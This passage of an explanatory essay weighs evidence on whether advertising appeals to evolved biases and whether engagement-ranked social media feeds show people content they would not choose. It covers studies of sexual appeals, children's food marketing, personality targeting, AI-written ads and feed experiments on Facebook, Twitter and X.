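An explanation based on the goals of people who post is compatible with one based on the biases of people who read. Acerbi cites evidence that people adjust how often they post according to the likes they get. If readers respond to outrage, writers who want attention will learn to supply it, and those who earn money from views will probably learn fastest. Acerbi concedes that readers are more likely to engage with emotional, negative and group-related content, and that platforms mainly optimise for engagement. His article is largely theoretical, and he leaves many of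 its predictions for other researchers to test.

The result may well be something nobody would meet offline. *Morality in the anthropocene* reports that people feel more outrage at immoral acts they learn about online than at those they witness in person. It suggests that extreme moral content works as a supernormal stimulus and can trigger unhealthy behaviour against people's better judgement. The difference in outrage is evidence that the cues are stronger online, but the claim that people act against their better judgement still rests on an analogy with fast food.

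### How easily people are persuaded

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people should have evolved to check what they hear, because listening to others is useful only if they don't mislead the listener too often. This is nearly the opposite of the critics' assumption that natural selection left people open to manipulation. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, Mercier (2021) calls the mechanisms that do this checking "open vigilance". People reject a message that clashes with what they already believe unless they have reason to trust its source or it comes with a good argument.

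Mercier concludes that people are "largely immune to mass persuasion" and that attempts at it, including advertising and political campaigns, nearly always fail. He says in strategy+business' *The evolution of trust* that even Nazi and Stalinist propaganda was surprisingly ineffective at changing minds. He accepts that some false beliefs become popular but thinks most of them have little effect on behaviour. For example, someone may enjoy repeating a rumour about a restaurant and keep eating there.

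Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that most people are less gullible than reputed, but is much more skeptical that deception is therefore rare and unsuccessful. Mercier's own exception for trusted sources gives advertisers plenty of opportunity to deceive, since they can hire someone people already trust.

A more basic problem is that vigilance is a check on claims, and many of the disputed appeals don't contain any. The jewel beetle had no false belief that an argument could have corrected. A face in an advertisement or a quarrel in a feed gets attention before the viewer judges whether anything is true, and a feed funded by advertising earns money from that attention even if the viewer believes none of it. Mercier's account therefore bears more on whether advertisements change minds than on whether feeds hold people's attention. Still, advertisers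 want more than attention, and someone who notices a shoe may not intend to buy it.

### Advertising as something people consume

Economists often infer what people want from what they do, an approach called revealed preference. On this view, somebody who watches videos for two hours probably values that more than the other things they could have done. *An Empirical Analysis of Complementarities Between the Consumption of Goods and Advertisements* points out that viewers can change channels, click away from many online advertisements and throw out junk mail unread. People therefore partly choose how much advertising they see.

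*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) models advertisements as one of the things people have a taste for, and assumes that those tastes stay fixed. Many economists had assumed instead that an advertisement without information must work by changing people's tastes. In the model, an advertisement and its product are what economists call complements, meaning that having one makes the other more valuable, as with popcorn and a film.

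Let U be a person's utility, or how well off the person is by his or her own standards. U depends on the amount x of the product and the amount A of advertising. The two are complements if

∂²U/∂x∂A > 0

which means that more advertising increases the value of an extra unit of the product. The order of the two derivatives makes no difference, so owning the product also increases the value of its advertising. Becker and Murphy thought this explained a well-known finding that people pay more attention to advertisements for a car after they have bought it.

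Becker and Murphy use a separate test for whether the advertisement itself makes people better or worse off. They call something a "good" if people would pay to have it, and a "bad" if people would pay to be rid of it or want compensation for putting up with it.

An example shows why the test matters. Suppose a pair of running shoes costs the equivalent of 4 units of utility. One advertisement makes owners feel like athletes, and another makes people without the shoes feel shabby.

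| | No advertisement | "Feel like an athlete" | "Feel shabby without them" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility without the shoes | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Utility with the shoes, before paying | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Most the person would pay for the shoes | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Does the person buy at a price of 4? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final utility | 10 | 11 | 7 |

Both advertisements sell the shoes, and both buyers act sensibly, because once they have seen the advertisement, buying is better for them than not buying. But the first buyer ends up better off than with no advertisement and the second worse off, a difference that sales figures don't show.

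Becker and Murphy accepted this and thought that television and radio mostly attract unpleasant advertisements. Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* quotes their view that such advertisements can "produce anxiety and depression" and still raise demand, much as a divorce can lead someone to drink more. Viewers put up with them because the programmes compensate. The second buyer in the example loses 3, so watching is worthwhile if the programme is worth more than 3. The company has caused a loss, but the viewer has agreed to it as part of a deal that is good overall.

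Becker and Murphy's model can also be used to criticise advertising. John Q (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, argues that most advertising is a bad by Becker and Murphy's own test, since people won't watch it without a programme. People also pay for subscriptions that remove advertisements, which is further evidence. John Q objects most to billboards, which take people's attention and give nothing in return, and wants to tax them. Commenters under his post gave good counterexamples. Readers buy glossy magazines that are almost entirely advertising, and one commenter had enjoyed an Argentinian restaurant he found through a flyer. The model doesn't cover the flyer, because it assumes that consumers already know everything relevant.

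The model also can't rule out that advertisers manipulate people's tastes, because it assumes tastes are fixed. Its argument about compensation depends on viewers being able to foresee how the advertisements will affect them and leave if the deal is bad. That is a strong assumption for adults and an implausible one for small children.

### Novels hold attention too

Defenders of choice can add that people have always liked things that hold their attention. Novels are full of love affairs, monsters, gossip and struggles for status, and *Why and How Did Narrative Fictions Evolve?* describes such features as "very close" to superstimuli. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* similarly claims that artists tend to exaggerate what pleases people in nature. Few people think that a novelist who keeps a reader up until two in the morning has wronged the reader. So something isn't exploitative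 merely because people respond strongly to its artificial cues or spend a long time on it.

The critics' best reply is that people can disapprove of their own choices. Hendlin calls this *akrasia*, Aristotle's word for acting against one's better judgement. Two hours of viewing is evidence that each next video was more tempting than getting up, but not that the person is glad to have spent the time that way. Economists have formal models of people whose impulses conflict with their considered wishes. Hendlin also objects to companies that make a product hard to resist and then blame overuse on customers' weak will.

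This reply works only where the conflict exists. Many readers are tired but happy after a late night with a novel, and the same may be true of many people after an evening on YouTube. Unlike a feed, a novel ends, and its author can't rewrite the next chapter according to where each reader paused. Those differences are a reason to suspect feeds more than books, but researchers have to measure whether people regret their viewing.

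### What the two sides would have to find out

Much of the disagreement comes down to three factual questions.

1. Do appeals to these biases sell? The critics expect faces, fear and borrowed prestige to change what people buy, while Mercier expects most advertising to have little effect. Clicks and glances can't settle this, because people may notice an advertisement and buy nothing.
2. Do feeds depart from what people want? Defenders treat viewing as good evidence of what people value. Critics expect a gap between what engagement ranking shows people and their stated preference, meaning what they say they want when asked.
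3. Is heavy use compulsive, and does it do harm? If people try to cut down and fail, or feel better after they stop, their continued use is weak evidence that they benefit. The answer depends partly on what counts as "addictive", which is itself in dispute.

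## Do appeals to evolved biases make advertising work?

Advertisers who put a face or a half-dressed model in an advertisement hope that people will notice it, remember or like it, and then buy the product. Each step may fail to lead to the next. Suppose 10,000 people see an advertisement for a tent, 65 click on it and 2 buy the tent. A new picture raises clicks to 98. If the extra 33 people clicked only because they liked the picture, the shop still sells 2 tents.

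### Does sex sell?

If any evolved bias sells products, sexual attraction should, because few cues mattered more to whether people left descendants. *The effect of exposure to sexual appeals in advertisements on memory, attitude* (Wirtz, Sparks and Zimbres, 2018) combined the results of experiments on sexual appeals in advertising. It gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

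| Outcome | Effect of a sexual appeal (d) | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising or recalling the advertisement | +0.38 | Yes, an increase |
| Recognising or recalling the brand | +0.09 | No |
| Liking the advertisement | −0.07 | No |
| Liking the brand | −0.22 | Yes, a decrease |
| Intending to buy | +0.01 | No |

In the review, which covered 78 studies according to the marketing publisher WARC, the average person who saw a sexual advertisement remembered it better than about 65 percent of the people who saw another kind (d = 0.38). They did not remember the brand any better, perhaps because they looked at the model and ignored the logo. Wirtz said in a University of Illinois news release that the review found "literally zero effect" on people's intention to buy.

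Men liked sexual advertisements more than other advertisements (d = 0.27) and women liked them less (d = −0.38), so the overall average for liking obscures opposite reactions. Intentions to buy could differ in the same way, in which case an advertiser might benefit from showing the advertisement only to men. These intentions are also self-reported. Still, the results count against inferring sales from attention, because the sexual appeal clearly got attention but did not make people keener to buy.

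### Food advertising and children

Advertising most clearly changes behaviour in children's eating. In a typical experiment, children watch a cartoon with advertisements for either food or something else, and researchers then measure how much of a snack they eat. *Association of Food and Nonalcoholic Beverage Marketing With Children and Adolescents’ Eating* (Boyland, McGale and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 96 studies for the World Health Organization. In the randomised trials, children who saw food marketing ate 0.20 standard deviations more. Their odds of choosing the test food roughly doubled, so if half the children would have chosen it without the marketing, about two-thirds would choose it after the marketing.

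The size of the effect varied widely between studies, and the reviewers could not explain why. It did not clearly depend on age, although the average age in the studies of eating ranged from 4 to 13. These experiments therefore give no clear evidence that children learn to resist advertising as they grow up.

The extra food is a small amount per day. *Unhealthy Food Television Advertising and Body Weight in Mexican Children* cites an earlier meta-analysis of 11 experiments, in which children ate about 60 kilocalories more (plausible range 3 to 117), roughly a small biscuit, after seeing food advertisements on television. *Sustained impact of energy-dense TV and online food advertising on children’s dietary intake* tested whether children make up for a bigger snack by eating less later, using 160 children aged 7 to 12 at holiday camps in Australia. Those who saw food advertisements in both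 a cartoon and an online game ate more at the next snack and did not eat less at lunch.

The evidence on buying is much weaker. Boyland and colleagues found only five studies of purchases. Three observational studies linked marketing to what families bought, in one case to healthier food, but a randomised trial and another experiment found no link. In a laboratory the food is free and within reach, while at home a child usually has to persuade a parent. Food marketing makes children ask for products more often, but five studies aren't enough to establish how often parents give in.

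It is also unclear how much an evolved taste for sugar and fat contributes to these results. If it explains them, advertisements for sweets should work better than advertisements for carrots. But of the 27 estimates of food choice that Boyland and colleagues pooled, only three concerned healthier food, and only one of those tested marketing for healthier food. Advertisements may instead work by reminding children of eating. Several governments restrict food advertising to children, and the evidence on intake is a reasonable basis for that whether or not the bias is inherited.

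### Messages too brief to see

In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, said he had increased sales at a New Jersey cinema by flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He reported that over six weeks popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by about 18 percent. He never published the data. In 1962 he told the trade magazine Advertising Age that he had collected too little data to mean anything, and researchers now generally regard the result as invented. The story had already alarmed the public by 1962, and several countries went on to ban subliminal advertising from broadcasting.

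Later laboratory experiments found a much smaller effect. In 2006 the psychologists Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus repeatedly flashed the name of an iced tea, Lipton Ice, for 23 milliseconds while people did a computer task. Thirsty people were then more likely to choose that drink, but the flashes did little for people who weren't thirsty. Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues reported in 2011 that the method did not make people more likely to choose a brand they already drank out of habit. In both experiments people chose within minutes of seeing the flashes. So a hidden message can sometimes direct an existing thirst towards one brand, as an ordinary poster can, but neither experiment showed that it can create a desire.

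### Television advertising and sales

The biggest studies of sales measure the overall effect of advertising, including any faces, jokes and celebrities, rather than the effect of particular appeals. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands. They measured the effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.01, for example, a brand that doubled its advertising would sell roughly 1 percent more.

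Shapiro and colleagues found substantially smaller advertising elasticities than earlier research had, and for a sizable share of brands the estimate was negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero. For more than 80 percent of brands, the last dollar spent on advertising brought in less than a dollar of profit. Only a third of brands made money on their television advertising as a whole. They checked that imprecise data did not account for these results.

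This is good evidence for Mercier's view that mass persuasion mostly fails, though he overstates it. An advertisement can increase sales and still cost more than it earns. Most of these brands were also already familiar to shoppers, and a new product may gain more from being noticed. But if advertisers could reliably turn evolved biases into purchases, the companies with the largest budgets and the most experience should have been doing it, and most of them were losing money on additional advertising.

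### Why companies can't tell

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) suggests that so many firms could overspend for years without noticing because the returns are hard to measure precisely. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a firm whose estimated return was zero could have lost half its money or made 50 percent on it.

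The trouble is that individual purchases vary enormously compared with what an advertisement can add. In a given few weeks most people buy nothing from a particular shop and a few spend hundreds of dollars. Lewis and Rao report that the standard deviation of sales is often ten times the average. Suppose it is $75 per person, and an advertisement truly raises sales by $0.35 per person. A company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect (80 percent power) at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The number of people it needs in each group, one that sees the advertisement and one that doesn't, is

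n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the true effect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent threshold and the 80 percent power. This gives

n = 2 × 7.84 × 75² / 0.35² ≈ 720,000

or about 1.4 million people in all.

That test shows only whether the advertisement had any effect. If it cost 14 cents per person and half of each sale is profit, an extra 35 cents of sales earns 17.5 cents, a return of 25 percent. The campaign would have broken even at 28 cents of extra sales. To tell 35 cents from 28, the company has to detect a difference of 7 cents, one-fifth as large as before. Because the required sample is proportional to 1/δ², it needs 25 times as many people, or 18 million in each group, and few advertisers have that many customers.

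Comparing people who happened to see an advertisement with people who didn't is cheaper but much less reliable. In this example, the advertisement explains about five parts in a million of the variation in spending. If the people who saw it already tended to spend even slightly more, that difference would be much larger than the advertisement's effect.

Clicks are far easier to measure than purchases. A test of the two tent pictures, with click rates of 0.65 and 0.98 percent, would need only about 12,000 people in each group. An advertiser who tests many pictures will therefore usually learn which one gets the most clicks, but seldom which one sells the most tents. This makes the third step of the critics' argument, that optimisers will find whatever triggers people's biases, much more plausible for clicks than for purchases.

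### Matching advertisements to personality

An appeal with little effect on average may still work on some people, as men's and women's different responses to sexual advertisements suggest. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested this in three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by Likes, using a database of people who had taken a personality test. In that database, people who liked "Stargate", for instance, tended to be introverted.

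The first campaign promoted a beauty retailer to women, with some advertisements designed for extraverts and some for introverts. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one. That was about 15 purchases per 100,000 women instead of 10, and the whole campaign produced 390 purchases. Matching made no difference to clicks, so clicks can understate the effect of targeting as well as overstate it.

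The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness to experience (a taste for novelty). Matching raised installations by 31 percent, but the gain came almost entirely from people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the mismatched advertisement, though the difference was small enough to be chance. In the third campaign, a calming message for a puzzle game ("Phew! Hard day?") got about 15 percent more installations from a mostly introverted audience than the company's usual message. That comparison is less informative, because the calming message might have done better with extraverts too. Matz and colleagues report evidence that the message's general appeal does not explain the whole effect.

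In 2018 the marketing researchers Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that these were not properly randomised experiments. Facebook's software selects the people in an advertiser's chosen audience who seem most likely to respond to each advertisement, rather than a random sample. Two advertisements aimed at the same group of introverts may therefore reach different people within it, and a difference in sales may be due to those people rather than the wording.

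Facebook delivered the crossword app's advertisements unevenly. Among people low in openness, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 and the mismatched one 8,926. An even random split would not produce this gap, though different budgets might. In the beauty campaign the groups were nearly equal in size, but they could still have contained different kinds of people. Matz's team replied that Facebook's optimisation was very unlikely to explain their results. Their design does rule out some alternatives, such as one advertisement being better overall, because that advertisement would have done better with both audiences. It can't rule out that Facebook's software showed the advertisement to keener buyers whenever it matched the audience.

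Researchers now call this problem divergent delivery, and in one later test on a major platform it could distort both the size and the direction of a measured difference. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes Meta employees, reports that advertisers can reduce it enough to make useful comparisons. Meta's "Lift" tests avoid it by withholding a campaign from a random group of users, but they measure whether a campaign worked, not which of two messages worked better. The purchase results from 2017 are therefore only suggestive. They are also weak evidence about evolved biases in particular, because matching relies on differences between people, while the critics' argument is mainly about what people share.

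One defence against targeting is to tell people about it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted* tested such warnings with political advertisements that did or did not match people's openness. The warnings did not remove the advantage of the matched advertisements. The study measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, so the result may not carry over to votes or purchases.

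### Advertisements written by AI

Matz's team had to write a separate advertisement for each personality, which a language model can do at almost no cost. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written iPhone advertisements as more effective when the message suited their extraversion or openness. For the message aimed at extraverts, people said they would pay $33 more for each standard deviation of extraversion, though nobody actually had to pay. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) compared AI-written and human-written advertisements for the same personalities and found almost no preference, with people picking the AI versions 51 percent of the time.

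Field tests have mostly measured clicks, and AI does raise click rates. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta trained on the click rates of past advertisements. It suggests new wordings to advertisers, who choose which to use. Over ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly gave about 35,000 advertisers either this model or one trained only to imitate good advertisements. The click-trained model raised the click rate by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 clicks per hundred views. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases. They trained on clicks because purchases were too rare and noisy, which is also why advertisers rely on clicks.

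In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains from a more recent Meta system. A language model rewrote promotional emails, guided by a second model that had learned from past tests which wordings did well. The researchers then sent 10 human-written and 40 AI-refined versions to 5.1 million people. People opened the best AI version 45 percent more often than the best human one. In two smaller tests, of a phone notification and another email, the gains were 47 and 36 percent.

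However, there were four times as many AI-refined versions as human ones. AI-refined versions took all six top places, but that would happen about 24 percent of the time even if the human and AI versions were equally good. Only 22 of the 50 versions did better than the average human one, and the version that the second model rated highest finished 43rd. Much of the gain therefore probably came from trying many versions and keeping the best. The ten-pictures method from shoe advertising works the same way, but AI makes the versions cheaper to produce. Lee and colleagues did not report whether anyone bought more.

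One Instagram campaign suggests that large gains may not last. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes the campaign, which was for an outdoor-activities company and is the source of the click rates in the tent example. Images from a system that learned from field tests got clicks from 0.98 percent of viewers, against 0.65 percent for a professional designer's. Eighteen months later, in a busy booking season, the AI images got 3.38 percent and the company's current human-made campaign got 3.24 percent. The AI images' relative advantage had fallen from about 50 percent to about 4 percent. The second comparison used different human designs, so the AI images may have aged or the human designs may have improved.

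Novelty could also explain part of the response to personalised video. Kapoor and Kumar (2025) report a randomised WhatsApp test in *Frontiers: Generative AI and Personalized Video Advertisements*. It compared personalised pictures, a generic video, and personalised videos in which an AI-generated presenter spoke to each customer individually. The personalised videos raised engagement by 6 to 9 percentage points. Zaino, in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, notes that each of the roughly 21,000 customers was exposed only once, so the test can't show whether people would keep clicking once such videos were common. A marketing team controlled the content, and AI only produced the videos.

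The most relevant study for evolved biases, *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), concerns faces. It used data from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites. Across the campaigns compared, AI-made images had a click rate of 0.76 percent and human-made ones 0.65 percent, but the gap disappeared among advertisements that the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign. A later version of the study also found stable conversion rates, according to BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns*, so AI images did not bring in extra buyers by making people who clicked more likely to buy.

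AI images got more clicks than human-made ones when they didn't look AI-made, and large faces were one of the features that made them look human-made. In *It does not look like AI*, a set of slides on the study, Netzer recommends images with more facial area. An evolved interest in faces might contribute to the extra clicks, but Exner and colleagues favour the explanation that people trust an image more if they think a person made it. Nobody varied face size at random, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

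A test on Google's advertising network supports the idea that people's opinion of AI affects whether they click on an advertisement. Advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19 percent more clicks than those made by human experts, according to NYU Stern. But telling people that AI had made an advertisement cut clicks by 31 percent, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. The picture was as eye-catching with the label as without it, and people can hardly have evolved an aversion to AI-made pictures.

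## Does ranking by engagement show people what they would not choose?

Unlike an advertisement, a feed earns money from attention whether or not anybody buys anything. If people's impulses conflict with their considered wishes, a recommender that learns only from behaviour will tend to show them what appeals to their impulses.

### Two selves in one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might refill the bowl, although the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host can't tell the two cases apart by how fast the bowl empties.

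In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which also considers what else the person could be doing. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the person really wants what the reflective self wants.

An invented example compares two feeds, with all values in the same arbitrary units.

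| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Items viewed per visit, on average | 5 | 20 |
| Average value of an item to the user | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Value of the same time spent elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net gain from a visit | 5 × (1.0 − 0.5) = +2.5 | 20 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −2 |

Feed B gets four times the engagement, so a company that judged the feeds by items viewed would choose it, even though Feed B's users would have been better off doing something else.

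The model explains how a feed could come to have B's figures. Suppose B starts with 8 items as good as A's. The reflective self has then had enough, but the impulsive self carries on through 12 more items that are worth nothing to the user, which brings the average value down to 0.4. In general, the expected net gain from a visit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item while the user is still interested, and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, q is the chance that the reflective self wants to continue, and p is the chance that the item appeals to the impulsive self. The user sees 1/(1 − q) wanted items on average, followed by p/(1 − p) unwanted ones. For feed B, q is 7/8 and p is 12/13, which gives 8 × 0.5 − 12 × 0.5 = −2.

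Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. In feed A it is zero. Suppose the company makes A more moreish without making it better. When p reaches 5/6, a visit lasts 10 items instead of 5, and the user's gain falls from 2.5 to zero. If p rises further, the reflective self, which also decides whether to open the app, expects a loss and stays away. Engagement therefore climbs steadily, then drops to zero when the user quits "cold turkey". By the same logic, feed B could keep only users who underestimate how long they will stay.

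A user who views 10 items in a visit could also have wanted all of them, in which case the gain would be 5. The visit is the same length either way, so even a company that cared only about its users' welfare could make this mistake. It also couldn't simply avoid moreish content, because some things appeal to both selves. However, the model isn't based on data, so it can't show whether real feeds are more like A or B.

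### What Twitter's ranking added

A person's feed may be angry because they chose to follow angry people, rather than because of the ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, therefore compared two feeds for each person. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users in the United States, the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking put first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

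The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisanship and hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each. Readers felt angrier after reading them (0.27) but a little happier (0.12). Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranking would leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test which rankings bring users back.

Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, so the critics' claim fails for the feed as a whole. The claim has more support for political tweets. People wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the ranked ones were also much angrier, by 0.75. Since Twitter's own tests had found that ranking increased the time people spent on the site, these results are good evidence that revealed and stated preferences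 differ over political content.

But the difference is small, and the participants were paid survey-takers who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. A comparison at one moment may also understate the effect of ranking. People follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and writers learn which posts it promotes, so the chronological feed already contains some of the ranking's effects.

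### Whose behaviour the ranking learns from

Behaviour can be a poor guide to what people would choose even if nobody has an impulsive self, partly because people favour items at the top of a list. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, rotating the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would pick it to read by about 40 percent. It did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought the post was, and few people gave position as a reason for their choice. A model that learns from clicks without correcting for position will partly learn from its own earlier rankings.

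The company also has to decide which behaviour to count. For *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) built a copy of a social media site with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing posts, each cut off after about 100 characters. Participants had two minutes to scroll and could click "Read more", like or share. In one British and three American studies, people's politics was a stronger predictor of what they liked and shared than of what they opened to read. A model trained on likes would therefore show people a narrower range of politics than one trained on reading. This doesn't justify counting viewing time, because people click "Read more" deliberately but may pause at something like a car crash without choosing to.

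A recommender also learns from other people. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested what happens when the most active users have the strongest views. They gave people lists of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions from extreme left to extreme right. Each person opened one article and said whether they would like or share it on social media. Among the 432 people who saw the articles in random order, those with strong views said they would like or share the article they opened about half the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent of the time for everyone else.

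Another 1,534 people then used lists that changed with each choice. In the neutral version, each click added 1 to an article's popularity, and everyone saw the same list. In the other version, a like or share added a further 100, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers had separate lists. Left-wing and right-wing readers clicked on the most extreme articles from their own side about 20 percent more often in this version than in the neutral one, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrist readers' choices did not clearly change.

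Strong partisans have so much influence because they like or share more of what they open. If they like or share half of it, each click adds 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 on average, while a click from a moderate who likes or shares 35 percent adds 36. The partisan's click therefore counts 1.4 times as much, and articles that move up the list then get more clicks because of their position. The advantage hardly depends on the size of the reward, since with a reward of 10 instead of 100 the partisan's click would still count 1.3 times as much.

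A moderate reader may therefore see more extreme articles that neither self asked for, because more partisan readers on the same side liked them. D'Ignazi and colleagues rewarded likes and separated the lists at the same time, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed to the change. In their simulations, separating the lists drove left and right apart more than rewarding likes did.

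### Experiments on live feeds

None of these studies changed what people saw on a real platform for any length of time. The best-known experiments that did so date from the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They gave some of the more than 20,000 participants on each platform a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual one. The researchers reported in 2023 that people with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but they found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. They also found none in companion experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources.

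Critics disputed how much these results meant. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, thought the research was sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because the academics relied on Meta for access and for knowledge of its systems. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced untrustworthy news in the usual feed. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranking. Milli and colleagues also note that changing some people's feeds can't show how ranking affects what everybody else posts.

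Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest that switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm on as well as off.

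Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right on several issues. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 25 percent of those given the algorithm thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who switched to the algorithm also started following more conservative activists. They would still see those activists' posts after returning to a chronological feed, which could explain why Meta's test found no effect.

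People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently from other participants. It was not the default, and only 24 percent of participants had been using it before the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, education and similar traits, but not for personality.

The experiment tested X's algorithm as a whole, so it is also unclear how much of the shift came from ranking by engagement. The algorithm showed posts by news organisations 58 percent less often than the chronological feed did, and posts by political activists 27 percent more often. It raised the share of conservative posts by 20 percent and of liberal posts by 3 percent. Engagement ranking could produce this pattern if conservative activists attract more replies, but so could a decision by the company.

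Other researchers have used browser extensions to change one element of a feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X with 1,256 people. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party and support for political violence, and identified those expressing at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's for a week. Each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed.

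Beckwith's news release, *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, describes the effect of "even small changes in exposure" to hostile content. "Small" is a fair description for the people who saw more of it, whose exposure rose by 23 percent, but exposure for the others fell by 91 percent, a large change that a platform is unlikely to make by accident.

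In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Two of the rankings moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, either with posts likely to interest both parties or with posts that defied stereotypes of the parties. The fifth added news from credible sources.

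| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of change | Feelings about the other party | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Algorithm off | 3 months | No clear change | Decrease |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | No clear change | Increase |
| | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No clear change | No clear change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer | No clear change |
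| | More hostile posts | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder | No clear change |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, averaged | Up to 6 months | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | Facebook down 22 seconds a day, Reddit down 12, X up 19 |

The degrees are points on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The results of the last two experiments are not directly comparable, because the 2.1 and 2.5 degrees concern warmth toward the other party alone, while the 1.5 is a change in the difference between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other.

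### Why the results differ

The answer depends partly on what researchers changed in the feed. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed contained less uncivil language than the usual feed but more untrustworthy content. Removing only hostile posts makes fewer other changes that could offset the effect.

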